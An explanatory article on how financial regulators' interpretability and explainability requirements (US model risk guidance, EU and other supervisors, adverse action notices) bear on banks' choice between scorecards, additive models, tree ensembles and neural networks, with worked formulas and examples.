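# Interpretability requirements for machine-learning models in financial regulation, and how they constrain the choice of learning method

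## Models in finance, and what it means to understand one

Interpretability requirements in finance are the laws, approval conditions and supervisory guidance that affect how banks, lenders and insurers explain and justify their models. A model is a statistical or mathematical method that turns data into an estimate the firm acts on, such as how likely a borrower is to default or what a policyholder's claims will cost. The requirements matter for machine learning because learning methods differ in how much a person can follow of how they work. A credit scorecard fits on a page or two, and a clerk can use it to work out an applicant's score by hand. A neural network may have thousands or billions of parameters, none of which means anything by itself.

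### What the models do, and who wants an account of them

The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the US Federal Reserve and the two other main federal bank regulators, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators considered too new and fast-moving, but it still covers a neural network that scores loan applications.

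Lenders use models to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, which often means making a payment more than 90 days late, from the applicant's credit record and finances. The lender compares the estimate with a cut-off and may also use it to set the interest rate. An insurer's pricing model estimates how often a policyholder will claim and how much each claim will cost. Under the internal ratings-based approach of the international Basel rules, a bank with its supervisor's approval can use its own default estimates in calculating how much capital it must hold. Trading desks use models to value contracts that have no quoted market price and to estimate how much a portfolio could lose.

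The first people to ask for an explanation of a model are usually the firm's own validators, experts who did not build the model and whose job is to find what is wrong with it. The Federal Reserve calls their work "effective challenge" and expects them to have both the expertise to criticise a model and the standing to get it changed. Among other things, they assess conceptual soundness, which means whether the model's design, assumptions and construction make sense, apart from how good its results look.

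Supervisors have a related worry. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, observes that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. The paper traces this point to 2001, when the Basel Committee was preparing to let banks use internal credit models and warned that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the ratings.

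People subject to a model's decisions also have an interest in understanding it. A US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. For insurance premiums, *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) adds shareholders and reinsurers to the interested parties.

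### From the scorecard to the neural network

Logistic regression is the usual starting point in credit. It estimates the probability of default ($y=1$) from inputs $x_1,\dots,x_p$ as

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_px_p+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. If input $x_j$ rises by one unit, the log-odds of default rise by exactly $w_j$, whatever the other inputs are.

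A scorecard is this formula in a form that a branch employee can use. The developer first cuts each characteristic into bins and gives each bin a weight of evidence:

$$\text{WoE}=\ln\frac{\text{share of all non-defaulters who fall in the bin}}{\text{share of all defaulters who fall in the bin}}.$$

Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, works through an example on a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. When monthly income was first divided into bins, the lowest bin held about 13.1% of the non-defaulters in the training data and 17.6% of the defaulters, so its weight of evidence is $\ln(0.131/0.176)\approx-0.30$. A logistic regression on these values gives a coefficient for each characteristic, and multiplying the coefficient by the weight of evidence and rescaling gives the points. Poretschkin starts the scale at 600, with every 20 additional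 points doubling the odds of repayment. With hand-drawn bins, a borrower gets 8 points with no payment 30 to 59 days late in the past two years, −14 with one, and −29 with two or more. One late payment therefore lowers the score by 22 points compared with none, which cuts the odds of repayment to a little under half.

Insurers more often use the generalised linear model, of which logistic regression is a special case:

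$$g(E[Y\mid x])=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p.$$

Here $E[Y\mid x]$ is the expected outcome, such as the number of claims, and $g$ is a link function the modeller chooses. If the link is a logarithm, each term becomes a multiplier. A coefficient of 0.18 for drivers in a certain district raises their expected claims by about 20%, since $e^{0.18}\approx1.20$. Laub and colleagues describe this as the most popular statistical model for general insurance claims.

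A straight line suits some inputs badly. Claims may be frequent among young drivers, fall through middle age and rise again among the old. The generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

$$g(E[Y\mid x])=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_p(x_p).$$

In an additive model, a reader can no longer summarize an input's effect in one number, but can see the whole effect by plotting the input's curve. A scorecard is a crude additive model that uses steps instead of curves. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, which a reader can plot as surfaces.

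Tree ensembles give up that separation. A single decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and anyone can follow it with a finger. Gradient boosting, the kind most common in credit, adds up many such trees:

$$F(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\nu\,h_m(x).$$

Each new tree $h_m$ corrects errors left by the earlier trees, and the learning rate $\nu$ shrinks its contribution. The same input can appear in dozens of trees, at different thresholds and combined with other inputs. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) note in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that a lender whose model has hundreds of trees has no coefficient table to give a regulator.

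The simplest useful neural network, in the notation of Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, with $\varphi$ for the activation function, is

$$f(x)=W_2\,\varphi(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

Each row of $W_1$ holds the weights of one hidden neuron, which takes a weighted sum of all the inputs and passes it through $\varphi$. A common choice of $\varphi$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ then combines the neurons' outputs. Deep networks stack many such layers, and a credit network would finish with $\sigma$ to produce a probability.

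Poretschkin ranks methods by how much of a model the data determine. Logistic regression, the generalised linear model and the scorecard are explicitly parameterised models, meaning that someone writes down the form in advance, with a modest number of parameters that each have a stated meaning. In a plain logistic regression, only the parameter values come from the data. Tree-learning algorithms also build the model's structure from data, and neural networks learn their own features as well. The ranking does not fully match how easy the models are to read. Poretschkin also built a semi-automated scorecard, whose bins came from a decision-tree algorithm. It ranks with the trees because the most data-driven step sets the level for the whole workflow, but the finished table is as easy to read as the handmade one.

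### Why a network's weights have no meaning of their own

The output of a network with one hidden layer is $\sum_j a_j\,\varphi(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, where neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, a constant $b_j$ and an outgoing weight $a_j$. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, so the function stays the same, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows. Which weight counts as "the weight from income to neuron 7" therefore depends on how the neurons happen to be numbered.

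The size of a weight is no more informative. With ReLU, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and constant by ten and divide its outgoing weight by ten without changing any applicant's prediction. An income weight of 0.3 in one network can therefore be 3 in another that makes the same predictions. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts $d!$ orderings and $d$ free scaling factors for a layer of $d$ neurons, so ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings. Rescaling doesn't work for some other activation functions, such as tanh, but Zhao and colleagues note that tanh networks let one flip signs instead, and reordering works whenever the neurons share an activation function. In a logistic regression, by contrast, any change to a coefficient changes somebody's predicted risk, unless the inputs duplicate one another.

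Even if a bank removed these symmetries by fixing the order and scale of its neurons by convention, each neuron would still respond to a mix of income, card balances and payment history that no one chose, and later layers would combine those mixes further. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that when thousands of parameters interact non-linearly, nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs.

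A model can still be readable as a whole when its individual weights have no meaning. Laub and colleagues require that people be able to follow cause and effect within an interpretable pricing model, but they explicitly do not require every parameter to have a meaning. For example, a small network that takes only the driver's age as input computes a curve, which an actuary can plot without looking at the weights.

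### Measuring how well a model ranks

Comparisons between these methods usually rest on the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Draw at random one borrower who defaulted and one who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model rated the defaulter as the riskier of the two:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(\text{defaulter})>s(\text{non-defaulter})\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's estimate of risk and a tie counts as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Bankers often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is $2\times\text{AUC}-1$. Poretschkin's handmade scorecard reached an AUC of 0.850 and the semi-automated one 0.852, so each put about 85 pairs in every 100 in the right order, for a Gini of 0.70.

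AUC depends only on how a model ranks borrowers. If a model halves every borrower's probability of default, its AUC stays the same, but a bank that used those probabilities to set prices or capital would get them badly wrong. AUC can also make a model look better than it is when defaults are rare. In the same data, about one borrower in fifteen defaulted, and the two scorecards scored only 0.36 and 0.37 out of 1 on average precision, which measures how many of the borrowers a model ranks as riskiest actually default.

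### Interpretability and explainability

People use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely, and sometimes in opposite senses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how a model's inner workings produce an output. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain to a person why the model produced that output, such as a recommendation to refuse an application. By these definitions every interpretable model is explainable, but the reverse is not true, because a firm may offer reasons for the output of a model whose workings nobody can follow. These post hoc explanations come from separate methods, such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to the output, while counterfactuals look for the smallest change that would have altered the decision.

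The US standards body NIST uses "explainability" and "interpretability" in the opposite senses to the Financial Stability Institute. In *AI RMF 1.0*, NIST's framework for managing AI risk, explainability concerns "how" and interpretability concerns "why", including what the output means to the user. NIST (2021) had earlier drawn on experimental psychology to argue that the two are distinct requirements.

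Both properties are matters of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may well have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it. The term "black box" is also ambiguous. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies it both to functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. A vendor may fully understand a scorecard that it keeps secret from applicants. Of these two kinds of opacity, only excess complexity results from the choice of learning method.

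Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, which is mostly what developers, validators and regulators need. A local explanation identifies the inputs that drove one output, which is what a refused applicant wants. A scorecard's full table is a global explanation, and the rows that apply to one applicant are a local explanation. That local explanation is still somewhat generic. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the weight of evidence behind a characteristic's points does not adjust to the rest of the applicant's record, so one late payment lowers the score by the same number of points whether the rest of the record is spotless or troubled.

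### Law, approval and guidance

How much a requirement constrains a firm's choice of model depends on its legal force. US lenders are legally bound to give reasons for refusing credit, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The consumer finance regulator, the CFPB (2026), writes the rules under that Act, most recently amending them in April 2026, and enforces them against the firms in its jurisdiction. A lender that cannot state its reasons breaks the law, however accurate its model is.

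The law does not require a bank to calculate its capital requirements with its own models, but a bank that wants to must first prove to its supervisor that they are acceptable. If the supervisor refuses a model, the bank can still use it for other purposes, such as checking its approved model.

Guidance is weaker still. The FDIC's *Role of Supervisory Guidance*, a rule from a US bank regulator, restates that guidance lacks the force of law. The Federal Reserve went further in its 2026 text on models, stating that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Under a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

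The EU's AI Act is binding and lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses, but it applies only to systems with the "capability to infer". A passage in the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on that phrase suggests that systems based on logistic regression fall outside the Act. Poretschkin finds the passage confusing and thinks it could also be read the opposite way. If such systems are excluded, a lender's choice between a handmade scorecard and a neural network would determine whether the Act covers its credit model.

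### The argument for explicit models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave an influential general argument against black-box models in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that was completely faithful to a black box would equal the black box, Rudin reasoned, and then nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin added that on structured data with meaningful features, complex methods often perform no better than simple ones once the analyst has prepared the data well. Applied to finance and joined to the regulatory duties, the argument runs as follows:

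1. The rules require a firm to give an account of its model.
2. A firm can give a worse account of a neural network than of an explicitly parameterised model.
3. Post hoc explanation tools do not close that gap.
4. The accuracy that a firm loses by using an explicitly parameterised model is small enough to accept.

Therefore firms choose explicitly parameterised models.

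## What bank supervisors ask of a model before and during its use

The first premise of that argument is that the rules require a firm to give an account of its model. For banks, most of this account falls under model risk management, the arrangements by which a firm develops, validates, monitors and governs its models. The main US text was SR 11-7, a supervisory letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with the revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 26-2 and the OCC numbers Bulletin 2026-13. Neither text specifies which learning methods a bank may use, but both affect the choice because some methods take a bank much more work to validate than others.

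### A model's path through the bank

Suppose a bank with a large book of personal loans wants to replace its scorecard with a neural network. It first enters the network in its model inventory, a register of the models it uses or is developing. The inventory should hold enough information for the bank to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together.

The bank then rates the network's risk. Under the 2026 guidance, the rating combines the model's inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and any limits in the data. Materiality depends on how much business depends on the output and what the bank uses it for. The scorecard and the network would judge the same applicants for the same loans, so they are equally material. Their inherent risk differs because the agencies state that it increases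 with complexity. The 2011 guidance had the same rule, and the OCC's handbook for its examiners, *Model Risk Management* (2021), reproduces it. The link to opacity is more direct in Britain, where the bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), counts a lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out.

Next, validators review the model's conceptual soundness. For a scorecard, they can do much of this by reading down the table and checking that each row makes sense, for example that the points fall as late payments increase. Poretschkin's handmade scorecard passes that check. Because a neural network has no such table, validators cannot read off the relation it has learned between income and default, though they can read about its architecture, its training data and the developers' tests.

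The 2026 guidance allows for this difficulty. The agencies wrote that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, but that for other models "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. An interpretability measure could be a SHAP ranking of the most important inputs. To benchmark the network, the bank would run it and a second model on the same applicants and investigate the cases where they disagree. Because the agencies wrote "or", on a literal reading a bank could support a network's soundness by benchmarking alone, without explaining the network. Its validators would still have to judge whether that evidence was good enough.

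Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened, and it treats every method alike. If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should see about 200 defaults. If the defaults were independent of one another, their standard deviation would be

$$\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.02\times0.98}=14.$$

A count of 210 would be unremarkable. A count of 260, more than four standard deviations above the expected number, would send the model back to its developers. Real defaults cluster in recessions, so a sensible bank allows a wider margin. A bank that predicts default within a year has to wait a year to check its predictions. Until then, it has tests on past data and the review of the model's design. It never learns how the applicants it refused would have paid.

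To monitor a model, the bank repeats the comparison for as long as the model is in use and looks for changes in customers, products or markets that could make it out of date. Some guidelines also prescribe a process for changing a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, and the Bank of England has noted that complex models may update automatically as new data arrive. When a bank alters one row of a scorecard, a validator can work out exactly which applicants gain and lose, but retraining a network may change every weight. Since individual weights have no fixed meaning, the validator then has to test the outputs again.

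Effective challenge applies at all of these stages. Under the 2011 guidance, the business staff who used a model were also supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. If a scorecard leads to a good customer being refused, a loan officer can find the row responsible and dispute it. With a neural network, the officer can object to the result but has no stated assumption to dispute.

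### How complexity turns into cost

The risk rating determines how much of this work the bank does. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank that deems a model immaterial is expected to do little more than keep it on the register and monitor its performance. The agencies expect closer oversight of more material models, and testing whose rigour matches a model's complexity as well as its materiality. A more complex model therefore gets a higher rating and needs more validation, so the bank pays for more of the validators' time.

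Neither version of the guidance puts a price on this, but invented figures can show how it might decide the choice of method. Suppose the network ranks borrowers better than the scorecard and saves the bank 0.05% of its loan balances a year in losses, while the extra validation and monitoring cost $500,000 a year. The network pays for itself once the balances $B$ satisfy

$$0.0005\,B>500{,}000,$$

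that is, above $1 billion. A bank with a smaller book does better with the scorecard even though the network is more accurate. The penalty probably does weigh most on smaller portfolios, because reviewing a model's design takes about as long for ten thousand borrowers as for a million.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the guidelines, ironically, make explainability matter most for the models that lack it. A model that lacks explainability and serves a high-risk use will probably receive a high-risk rating. Banks apply the requirements more often and more intensively to models with higher ratings, and many of those requirements depend on somebody understanding the model.

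Some in the industry think supervisors overdo this. In a white paper on the older guidance, Google, which sells AI services to banks, asked regulators to clarify that using AI or machine learning does not by itself put a model in a high-risk tier. The US guidance ties risk to complexity, not to the use of AI, so an additive model with a dozen readable curves need not be rated riskier because an algorithm fitted the curves.

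### What changed in April 2026

Banks had complained about the 2011 guidance for some time. The law firm Davis Polk describes a widespread view that it was too prescriptive and yet unclear in key areas. In October 2025 a trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), asked the government to clarify how the guidance applied to AI, and to close gaps in agency staff's knowledge of AI so as to "alleviate ungrounded concerns". The main differences between the two texts, most of which another law firm sets out in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), are these:

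| | 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) | 2026 guidance (SR 26-2) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | Only a "complex" method; no simple arithmetic, and no fixed rules without such theory |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion at the FDIC from 2017 | Most relevant above $30 billion in assets |
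| Frequency of review | At least once a year for each model | No set interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed, with suggestions about pay | Enough to remain objective |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor, independent validation, contingency plans | An understanding of the model, monitoring and outcomes analysis |
| Departure from the guidance | Formally non-binding, but written in terms of "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for departure alone |
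| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

The agencies added that the guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion threshold if it has significant exposure to model risk, for reasons that include the prevalence and complexity of its models. A community bank that lends by scorecard would normally fall outside the guidance, but switching to a neural network might bring it within scope.

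The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also rescinds the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and the 2021 examiners' handbook. The handbook told examiners to assess whether a bank's risk ratings took explainability into account. Where a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, it called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The 2026 guidance is less specific and mentions interpretability only as one practical alternative to evaluating a model's theory.

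### How much of the constraint survives

The threat of supervisory action now constrains a bank's choice of method much less. An examiner who finds a neural network with little validation can no longer criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. Supervisors may still act on a breach of law or an unsafe practice, but opacity alone would probably not qualify as either. They would be more likely to act against a bank that made many loans based on a neural network's scores, ignored rising defaults and could not work out what had gone wrong.

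The new sentence on criticism is also part of a wider retreat, in which federal regulators have recently raised the threshold for issuing and escalating supervisory criticism of any kind. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on them to scrap those policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

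Much of the constraint inside banks remains. The 2026 guidance keeps the rule that complexity raises inherent risk, and large banks still have the validation teams and written policies they built under the old text. Sullivan & Cromwell advises them to keep protections that match their risks, and thinks the new text may endorse the tailored frameworks some banks had already adopted. But banks now have more freedom to decide how much weight to give complexity. A bank that wants to use a network for lending can reduce the work of validating it by changing its own policy, though it must still comply with the law on adverse action notices and get approval for a capital model. The guidance is less than eight months old, so it is too early to tell whether many banks have changed their methods as a result.

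### Generative and agentic AI

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which produces new content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, such as querying a database or sending a payment. It therefore does not cover a large language model that reads a loan file and drafts a recommendation.

The agencies defined neither term, and some systems are hard to classify. Suppose a language model extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and passes the figure to a scorecard. The scorecard is a model under the guidance, but the extraction arguably is not. If the language model misreads a statement, the score will still be wrong, so a careful validator would test the two together.

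Banks must still manage the excluded systems. The agencies wrote that a bank's ordinary risk management and governance should determine the controls. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must confront the risks even if regulators find it impractical to write definitive guidance. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to resolve many concerns themselves, especially about AI agents.

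In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, particularly banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that they had issued it.

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by June examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations. In July the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, called for lighter regulation of low-risk uses (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). In September the four federal regulators of banks and credit unions proposed new guidance on third-party risk, which is relevant because many banks buy their generative models from outside suppliers. The regulators extended the comment period in November (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party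 risk management guidance*, 2026).

The states have been more active. In September the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect a bank's AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of these banks are far below the federal threshold of $30 billion, so a small bank may now get more questions about its AI from its state examiner than the federal guidance would lead it to expect. The same month, state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

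On 4 November, the OCC gave its examiners *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework that is the fullest federal text on the excluded systems. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of that autumn. It uses the term for the technologies that US law had until then called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, rather than for machines that surpass humans. The framework lists sixteen areas of control, from data governance to cybersecurity, and covers lending decisions among other uses. The OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April principles already cover other AI.

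In April, the OCC joined the other agencies in stating that complexity itself adds to a model's risk. Its November framework instead suggests that banks may classify risk by the potential consequences of a failure, how much agency they give the system and the degree of human oversight, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the technology. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A bank could apply both ideas together, since consequences resemble what the April guidance calls materiality. But under the November framework, a bank has less reason to prefer a simple method for its own sake.

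Explainability does return in the OCC's framework, in a modest role. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists it with reversibility, data sensitivity and other factors that a bank could weigh when it classifies a use. The OCC also warns that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the rules, and that a bank's legal obligations stay the same whatever technology it uses. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks but indicates what examiners may ask about.

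### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Supervisors elsewhere have kept closer to the older American model, and some have extended it to AI by name.

The PRA's statement on model risk management, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models, but it covers all the models those banks use, including those used for loan decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA expects banks to understand a model's merits and limitations and to communicate them to its users. The PRA treats a lack of explainability as a source of complexity, which gives a British bank a direct reason to rate a neural network as riskier than a scorecard.

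Canada's supervisor, OSFI, issued its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, effective 1 May 2027. It replaces a 2017 guideline for deposit-takers, but covers insurers as well as banks and explicitly includes AI and machine learning. In the 2023 draft, OSFI expected validators to ensure that the relevant stakeholders could understand a model. This test is more demanding than the American one, since a bank could benchmark a network thoroughly without making it understandable to anyone.

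Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. The proposal covers all financial institutions and, unlike the US guidance, includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, complexity and how heavily they rely on it, so more complex uses would again face closer control.

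The strictest rule concerns third-party models. Under the model management standards that the Central Bank of the UAE issued in November 2022, a bank that does not fully understand such a model must not consider it fit for purpose. A bank could meet this rule with a vendor's scorecard if the vendor supplied the full table and explained how it was built. Full understanding is harder to reach with a large neural network, since even the vendor may be unable to trace how the inputs combine to produce a score. Other supervisors allow for incomplete information. Japan's financial regulator accepts that validators may have to work from the best information available, and the 2011 US guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when a vendor withheld details.

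None of these rules bans a specific learning method. The UAE comes closest, but its test is whether the bank understands the model, so even a vendor's scorecard could fail if its formula is secret.

### Proposals to relax the requirements, and objections to them

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who do not write for the Bank for International Settlements, suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least sufficiently informative explanations of black boxes. They add that one explanation method may not be enough for a complex model, so firms might need several. The required level of explainability would depend on how risky the use is.

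They then propose two ways to deal with models that perform well but are hard to explain. The milder is to make developers justify a complex model by running it alongside a simpler challenger model and showing how much it improves performance in a variety of scenarios with substantially different inputs. A network that beat the scorecard only on typical applicants in ordinary years would not meet this requirement.

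The bolder proposal is a limited waiver, under which supervisors would let a firm use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models, the shortfall were limited, and the risk of the use were acceptable. In return, the firm would strengthen human oversight and test often whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, with outsiders doing some of the tests. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions. If failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model at short notice.

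These proposals assume that complex models sometimes perform much better, but the paper also cites OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, who hold that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. If complex models are no more accurate in most lending, the duty to justify complexity would rule out most of them, and few would qualify for a waiver.

It would also be hard to decide which models qualify. A supervisor would have to judge whether a model's explainability gap is limited, but according to the same paper, there are no universally accepted metrics for whether a post hoc explanation is correct or complete. Two examiners could reasonably disagree about the size of the same network's gap.

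Superior performance can be a sign that something is wrong. For example, the training data may include a field that staff fill in only after a borrower has fallen behind, such as the date of the first call from the collections department. A model that uses this field will perform very well on past loans but much worse on new applicants, for whom the field is always empty. A validator reading a scorecard would spot the field at once, but it is easier to miss among a neural network's several hundred inputs. Repeatability tests would not reveal the problem, because the model gives the same answer every time. A suspiciously large lead over the challenger model might reveal it. Monitoring would too, but only after the bank had lent the money.

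The safeguards also cost money. A lender that must be able to stop using its network at short notice needs, in practice, a second model, such as a scorecard, and must pay to keep both validated and up to date.

Google's white paper argues instead that extensive, continuing tests of outcomes should be the main way to satisfy regulators that a model is fit and sound. This would suit fraud detection, where a bank often learns within weeks whether a flagged payment was fraudulent. It suits lending less well, because loans take a year or more to go bad and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

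The 2026 guidance in the United States sets no enforceable standard of explainability, so a bank needs no waiver from it to use a strong but opaque model. Proposals for such waivers matter more in places such as the UAE, where banks are required to understand the models they buy.

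## The explanation owed to a person refused credit

A US statute requires every lender, including those that no bank supervisor examines, to give reasons for refusing credit, and refused applicants can sue a lender that fails to comply. This makes the duty harder for lenders to escape than the guidance on model risk.

### The American notice

Congress added the duty to explain a refusal to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes the Senate report that explained the change. The senators reasoned that lenders who had to explain their refusals would be less inclined to discriminate, and that refused applicants would learn where their credit was deficient. Their examples of useful reasons, each of which could be a row in a scorecard,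 were a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and too much existing debt.

Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The same applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless it does so for all or nearly all accounts of that class. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A notice that mentions only the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is expressly insufficient. A lender therefore cannot write only that its model gave the applicant 70 points and 112 were needed, even if that is why it refused.

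The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone based on a scoring system may give only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

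The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. But it must name the real factor even when the link to repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

Many lenders combine a score with other checks, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If a neural network turns an applicant down, the lender must take its reasons from the network, even if a loan officer would have refused the same person for a reason that is easier to explain. If the network passes the applicant and an officer then refuses, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the applicant's score falls in a grey band and an officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both the network and the officer's review.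 A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy must disclose that rule when it applies.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a second duty when a lender relies even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. It must also list, in order of importance, up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused after a review of their rent payments has different rights depending on how the lender got the record.

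Meeting one duty does not satisfy the other. If a lender's network takes a bureau's credit score as one of 200 inputs, the key factors explain only the bureau's score. The applicant is also entitled to the reasons for the lender's own decision, which may lie in the other 199 inputs. Under the commentary, listing the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### Choosing the reasons from a scorecard

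The commentary describes two compliant methods for picking the principal reasons. Both compare the points the applicant received for each factor with the average for that factor. One takes the average over applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other takes it over all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. A lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to either.

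This example applies the first method to a scorecard with three factors: card utilisation (the share of their card limits the applicant has used), length of credit history, and recent enquiries (other lenders' checks on the applicant's record).

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall | Place in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 20 | 45 | 25 | First |
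| Recent enquiries | 15 | 30 | 15 | Second |
| Length of history | 35 | 40 | 5 | Third |

The applicant has 70 points in total and the comparison group averages 115. The gap of 45 points is exactly the sum of the three shortfalls, so the lender can attribute 25 of the 45 missing points to card utilisation. This works for any score of the form

$$S(x)=b+\sum_j s_j(x_j),$$

where $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for factor $j$. If $\bar s_j$ is the comparison group's average for that factor and $\bar S$ is its average total, then

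$$\bar S-S(x)=\sum_j\big(\bar s_j-s_j(x_j)\big).$$

Every missing point belongs to exactly one factor. The method requires only that the points for each factor not depend on the other factors. The functions $s_j$ can have any shape, so the method suits a generalised additive model as well as a scorecard.

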